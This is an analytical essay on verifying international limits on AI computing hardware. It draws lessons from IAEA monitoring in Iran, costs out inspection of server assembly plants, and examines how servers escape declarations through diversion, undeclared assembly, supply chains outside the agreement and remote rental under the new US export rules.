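For three more years, inspectors could at least see the centrifuges Iran had installed. Before June 2025 they knew of more than 20,000 in three enrichment plants, but they couldn't tell how many others were in storage. A register of data centres would have the same weakness if nobody monitored assembly, because it would show a state's installed accelerators but not those in a warehouse.

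Then the inspectors could no longer monitor the installed centrifuges either. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Strikes hit one building at a research centre in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors, destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A government might fear that declaring the addresses of its AI plants could help an attacker, although a large server factory would be hard to hide.

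Another war began in February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reported that the agency had no information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges and couldn't say whether Iran was still making or assembling them. Inspectors hadn't entered the workshops since February 2021. They visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June 2026. In September, France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that inspectors had seen no declared facility since that visit, in a statement published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

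There was little progress by late November. The IAEA's November report encouraged Iran to move towards inspections in "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 19 November, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

One dispute shows why a declaration needs an exact address. On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said 17 months later that it still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

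Iran could set up its centrifuge workshops again elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place for Iran to rebuild its programme, from making components to enriching uranium. The assessment concerns possible uses of the site and doesn't establish that Iran makes centrifuges there.

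### Why a gap is hard to repair

A missing year of production makes every later total uncertain. Suppose inspectors lose access to Harbour Electronics for a year. When they return, the plant's records show 172,800 trays, but its lines could have built about 200,000. The other 27,200 trays would hold 108,800 accelerators, so the inspectors' running total could be wrong by that many even if they monitored the plant perfectly from then on.

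Inspecting a plant after assembly wouldn't help much. By then, the finished trays have left, the staff have reused the space, and the production records date from a time when nobody outside the company was checking them. Interviews and electricity bills might narrow the range, but they couldn't give a reliable count of the trays.

AI inspectors might have an advantage over the IAEA, because many assemblers buy their accelerators from abroad. If a foreign packaging company recorded sending 691,200 accelerators to Harbour Electronics that year, the plant couldn't have built 27,200 extra trays without another supplier. A country that made its own accelerators, boards and trays could withhold all of these records at once, and its missing year would then look much more like Iran's.

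The uncertainty would also matter less over time, as newer accelerators outperformed the missing ones. But a gap in accounting for recent production could hide a large share of a country's computing power for years.

An agreement could limit the damage by sending the data out of the country quickly. Article 14 of the IAEA model text already protects automatic data transmission from surveillance devices to the agency. If a tray plant sent its test log and camera data abroad every day, a government that ended cooperation could block new data but couldn't take back what had already been sent. The agency should also treat a camera that stops transmitting as urgent and visit the plant within days.

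### How many inspectors would it take?

By the earlier estimate, 18 to 60 tray plants account for about 90% of output, so this illustrative calculation uses 20 and 60 plants.

It assumes that a team of four spends two days at the plant and three more on preparation, travel and writing up the results, so one visit takes 20 working days in total. Each inspector has 160 days a year for this work, after leave, training and other duties.

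The estimate for permanent monitoring assumes one gate per plant, open all year. One inspector can cover about 1,600 of the year's 8,760 hours, so keeping two people on duty takes 11 inspectors. Keeping four on duty, as the Americans did on each shift at Votkinsk, would take 22. That fits reasonably well with the INF limit of 30, which also had to cover managers, technicians and cooks. The cost column assumes €200,000 a year per inspector, including travel but not equipment.

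| Method | Inspectors for 20 plants | Inspectors for 60 plants | Yearly cost for 60 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | 3 | 8 | €1.6 million |
| Four visits a year | 10 | 30 | €6 million |
| Two people always at the gate | 220 | 660 | €132 million |
| Four people always at the gate | 440 | 1,320 | €264 million |

The estimates for visits could easily double if plants were large or managed access took a long time to arrange. A plant with several gates would need more people than the table lists, though cameras and automatic scanners could replace some of them.

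Even the expensive options cost little compared with the hardware. Harbour Electronics ships about $28 billion worth of accelerators a year, at $40,000 each, and posting two people at its gate would cost €2.2 million. Recruiting hundreds of inspectors acceptable to every host country would probably be harder than paying them. Much of the work would also be dull, and inspectors may get bored and miss the rare box that matters.

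Quarterly visits, with daily copies of the test log, therefore seem a sensible standard for most plants. The agency could reserve permanent gate monitoring for plants with repeated unexplained shortages, or for a few large plants in the countries that distrust each other most. It would need about 83 inspectors to keep two people always on duty at five plants and visit the other 55 quarterly.

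## How servers can escape an assembly declaration

An assembly declaration describes servers only as they leave a plant, and only in participating countries. Inspectors could confirm every tray that Harbour Electronics builds and might still not know where those trays are a year later. The table lists four ways to obtain computing power that a declaration would miss, even if every declaration were truthful.

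| Failure | What happens | Would truthful declarations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Servers leave a declared plant and end up with someone other than the stated buyer | No |
| Undeclared assembly | A plant that nobody has reported builds servers | Only in combination with accelerator suppliers' records |
| Parallel supply | A country outside the agreement makes its own accelerators and servers | No |
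| Remote use | Someone rents declared servers over the internet for a use that the agreement restricts | No |

### Servers diverted after they leave the plant

Most of the public evidence on diversion comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since 2022. The largest prosecution, the one involving replica servers, concerns a manufacturer widely believed to be Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, on the instructions of three people linked to the manufacturer. Many of these servers were assembled in the United States. The servers often went first to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, and finally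 to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Public accounts differ on how many servers were involved. An FBI official spoke of hundreds, while EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107. Server prices suggest there were more. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, infer an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 5,600 to 7,100 servers. The servers in the indictment were older and may have cost less, so the number could be higher.

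The allegedly false records all concerned what happened after assembly. Documents named the Southeast Asian company as the end user, and the replica servers were meant to convince auditors that the real ones were still in its warehouse. The American plant could have declared its output correctly, with Taiwan as the next destination, and an official would have had no reason to question the declaration.

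One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro itself isn't a defendant.

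The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a later indictment over servers that allegedly went to China through third countries with false paperwork. In August, Taiwan also indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide server exports to China. The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

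### How many accelerators have reached China?

Nobody has a reliable total, and the available estimates cover different things.

| What the estimate covers | Accelerators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia couldn't find in its first audit of one customer, Megaspeed | About 50,000 | Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them |
| Shipments that one intermediary allegedly helped arrange | About 240,000 | Relies on two people who know the intermediary |
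| All restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | Roughly 490,000 to 1.5 million | Converted from an estimate of electricity use |

The estimates may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The first two come from *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia servers to Chinese firms. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia's auditors initially found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia says it identified the others after visiting more warehouses, but hasn't said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

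SemiAnalysis gives the largest estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, note that this excludes the chips Nvidia designed to stay within American limits. An H100 needs about one kilowatt of data-centre power, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million of them. If all the chips were in NVL72 racks that drew 220 kilowatts each, it could power only about 490,000.

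SemiAnalysis reaches its conclusion partly by comparing the number of GPUs shipped from the countries that make them with the number installed in data centres outside China. The comparison covers the whole world and uses private data. Governments could make the same comparison with official figures if they had assembly declarations and a register of data centres.

Its trade evidence is more mixed. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. But China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. Nanos and colleagues rely more on the high average price of the servers, since ordinary ones cost far less. They estimate this trade at $11 billion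 or more in 2026.

Some advanced Nvidia chips are in China legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now considers licences for chips such as the H200 case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing sales in December 2025. Dent notes in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (2026) that illegal exports have apparently continued despite the looser rules. An investigator who found an H200 in Shanghai would therefore need its serial number and the licence records to tell whether someone had smuggled it.

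### Checking buyers and locations

The simplest check on a buyer is whether it could use what it has ordered. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Assembly records would make such orders easier to notice. If several plants together declared 500 NVL72 racks for one customer, an official could calculate that the racks needed up to 110 megawatts and ask which site could supply that much power.

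Sellers already make some of these checks, but they have a commercial reason to accept a doubtful explanation, and their staff may be part of the scheme. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly gave false records to the manufacturer's compliance team, so an agency shouldn't rely on the seller's assurances alone. A government or an independent auditor could check large buyers before the first delivery and again after the servers arrive.

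At the second visit, the auditor would start with the assemblers' list of serial numbers. In a case like Megaspeed's, the auditor would look for 136,000 particular chips rather than just count the chips in each warehouse. Anyone could then see how many remained unmatched without relying on Nvidia's word. As with board inspections, auditors would also need to confirm some chips' identities electronically.

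Investigators can also follow individual shipments. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought were likely to be diverted to China. Trackers can provide good evidence for a prosecution, but they aren't a way to account for millions of accelerators, because someone must already suspect a shipment before putting a tracker in it.

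Location verification would check the chips after delivery. In one version, a trusted computer sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its own cryptographic key. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a computer in Singapore got a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slower reply wouldn't prove that the chip had moved, because ordinary network delays could also slow the reply.

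The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to put some form of location verification on advanced chips before sending them abroad, and to tell the US government if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Nvidia has increased its own chip tracking in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites.

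Such a system needs a list of the chips that should reply. A chip can't reply if it is in storage, switched off or disconnected from the internet, so a missing reply may have an innocent explanation. The assembly record would tell the agency which chips exist, which board each one is on and who first received it. Inspectors could then concentrate on buyers with an unusually large number of chips that never reply. Many older accelerators may lack the necessary software, and an American law would do little about chips that Huawei designs and sells in China.

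### Assembly at an undeclared plant

A secret plant could build trays with modest equipment, but it would still need accelerators. The other things it needs are easier to get.

| What the plant needs | How useful the upstream trace is |
|---|---|
| Loose accelerators or finished boards | Good: few suppliers, and each item has a serial number |
| Networking modules and cold plates for a particular tray | Fair: orders could be for repairs |
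| Test equipment and electricity | Poor: other factories use similar amounts |
| Pumps and chillers for liquid cooling | Poor: many industries buy them |

A truthful declaration from another plant wouldn't identify the secret one. But comparing it with packaging companies' records could show that some accelerators, like the 4,000 unexplained Rubin GPUs in the earlier example, hadn't reached any known plant. The packaging companies' records alone would list only the buyers, some of which might be trading firms with no factory.

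American prosecutions suggest that this route deserves attention, because several involve GPUs or other chips, not just finished servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, on a December 2025 case, alleges that intermediaries obtained Nvidia GPUs by giving false information about the customers, and that export papers misdescribed the goods as generic computer parts. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an earlier case that also involves GPUs and allegedly false paperwork. Its March 2026 release, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, accused three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand.

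Someone in China would presumably have had to install those GPUs in servers. If so, plants elsewhere could have declared all their trays honestly, and their declarations would still have omitted the finished servers.

The rule suggested earlier, under which packaging firms could supply only plants that report, would help close this gap. It would need exceptions for repairs and research. It would also have to cover board makers, and resellers, who might otherwise buy from a declared plant and supply an undeclared one.

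Used hardware is harder to control. If owners resold 1% of the world's frontier AI chips each year, about 200,000 would come onto the market annually, based on the earlier figure of 20.2 million. A secret plant could buy some of these without affecting any packaging company's current shipments. To catch this, data centres would have to report the serial numbers of accelerators they removed, and refurbishers would have to report what they did with them. The original assembly record would help establish where a used board came from, but not who bought it last.

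### A supply chain outside the agreement

China could decline to join and keep building Huawei's accelerators into servers at its own plants. Even honest declarations from members would not show these servers. If members also declared their exports, they would at least reveal which boards and trays they had sent to China.

The size of the gap depends on whether one counts accelerators or computing power. This rough, illustrative calculation for 2026 uses Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators. It assumes that other Chinese companies make 500,000 and the rest of the world makes 10 million. It also assumes that each Chinese accelerator has 80% of an H100's computing power and that the others average three times an H100's. That average is a little below Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia because many custom chips are weaker.

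| Measure | Chinese accelerators | All others | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number made | 2 million | 10 million | 17% |
| Computing power, in H100s | 1.6 million | 30 million | 5% |

The estimate of China's share depends most on how many accelerators the rest of the world is assumed to have made. If it made 7 million, China's share would be 22% of accelerators and 7% of computing power. If it made 14 million, the shares would be about 13% and 4%. China's 16% share of server revenue doesn't confirm the estimate, because that revenue includes ordinary servers and servers with foreign accelerators.

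Even 5% could be enough for several large AI projects, and Epoch AI estimates that the number of accelerators Huawei makes will nearly double in 2026. But ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese chip and memory makers couldn't produce even their current "meager amounts" without foreign tools. It favors tighter control of those tools, which could limit how large the gap becomes but would also give China another reason to develop its own.

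Chinese companies can also design accelerators and have foreign factories make them, as Huawei allegedly did through Sophgo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an American rule that took effect in November 2026, gives chip designers in countries such as China fewer ways to show that their chips don't need a licence. If packaging plants abroad reported such orders, part of China's supply would become visible without its cooperation, but there would be no such record of the remaining production.

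If China didn't take part, some of its computing power would still be visible. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's computing power. Declared plants may well have assembled many of the machines that contain them, and the remotely accessed machines are in data centres outside China, which members could ask to declare them. Assembly records would help analysts separate these foreign machines from Chinese production, but analysts would still have to estimate Chinese production from satellite images, company filings and intelligence.

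Members of an agreement without China could still learn about one another's hardware. But the agreement would be a poor basis for limiting AI development, because members would restrict themselves while a major competitor could expand without reporting anything. The United States would probably refuse such a limit, even if only a small share of the world's computing power were outside the agreement.

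### Renting declared servers from abroad

A company can use a server without possessing it. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

The November 2026 rule restricts this business. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies to re-exports and transfers within a country.

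Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. For accelerators equal to four H100s each, it would be about 190, or fewer than three NVL72 racks. The threshold applies to the combined total of data centres linked closely enough to work as one.

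The rule also requires a licence if a data centre imports accelerators for a permitted customer and later wants to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

Most exports of advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. These reports might give a government another record to compare with an assembly declaration.

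A count at the factory can't replace the remote-access rule, because a server's user can change without any change to the server. Suppose a Malaysian data centre installs 20 declared NVL72 racks, containing 1,440 GPUs, and rents them to a local bank in January and a Chinese AI developer in February. The assembler's declaration is still accurate, every serial number matches, and location verification correctly places the GPUs in Malaysia. Only the data centre's customer records show that the user has changed.

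The American rule also has a gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress is considering broader powers over remote access, and Patel and colleagues report that the House of Representatives has passed a bill they call RASA. The rule could also change, since the government is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

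Under an international agreement, data centres could declare their large customers as well as their hardware. An illustrative entry for the Malaysian site might look like this:

| Field | Entry for February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators installed | 1,440 Rubin GPUs, with serial numbers |
| Largest customer | Customer A, with its ultimate parent in China |
| Accelerators rented to that customer | 1,000 |
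| Period | 1 to 28 February |

The agency could keep customers' identities confidential and publish only totals by country. Data centres would still object, because their customers might not want even the agency to know how much computing power they use. A high threshold would help by exempting most ordinary customers. It would also make the declarations easier to check, since a data centre should have contracts, invoices and usage logs for any customer renting hundreds of accelerators.

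Assembly records would help show whether any data centres were missing from the list. They couldn't show whether Customer A was acting for someone else, so data centres would need to check who owned and controlled their customers.

An AI agreement might restrict certain kinds of training no matter who does it, so knowing the customer may not be enough. The data centre would then have to declare what its largest customers were using the accelerators for, and inspectors would need a way to check this. An assembler could help only by confirming which machines to examine.
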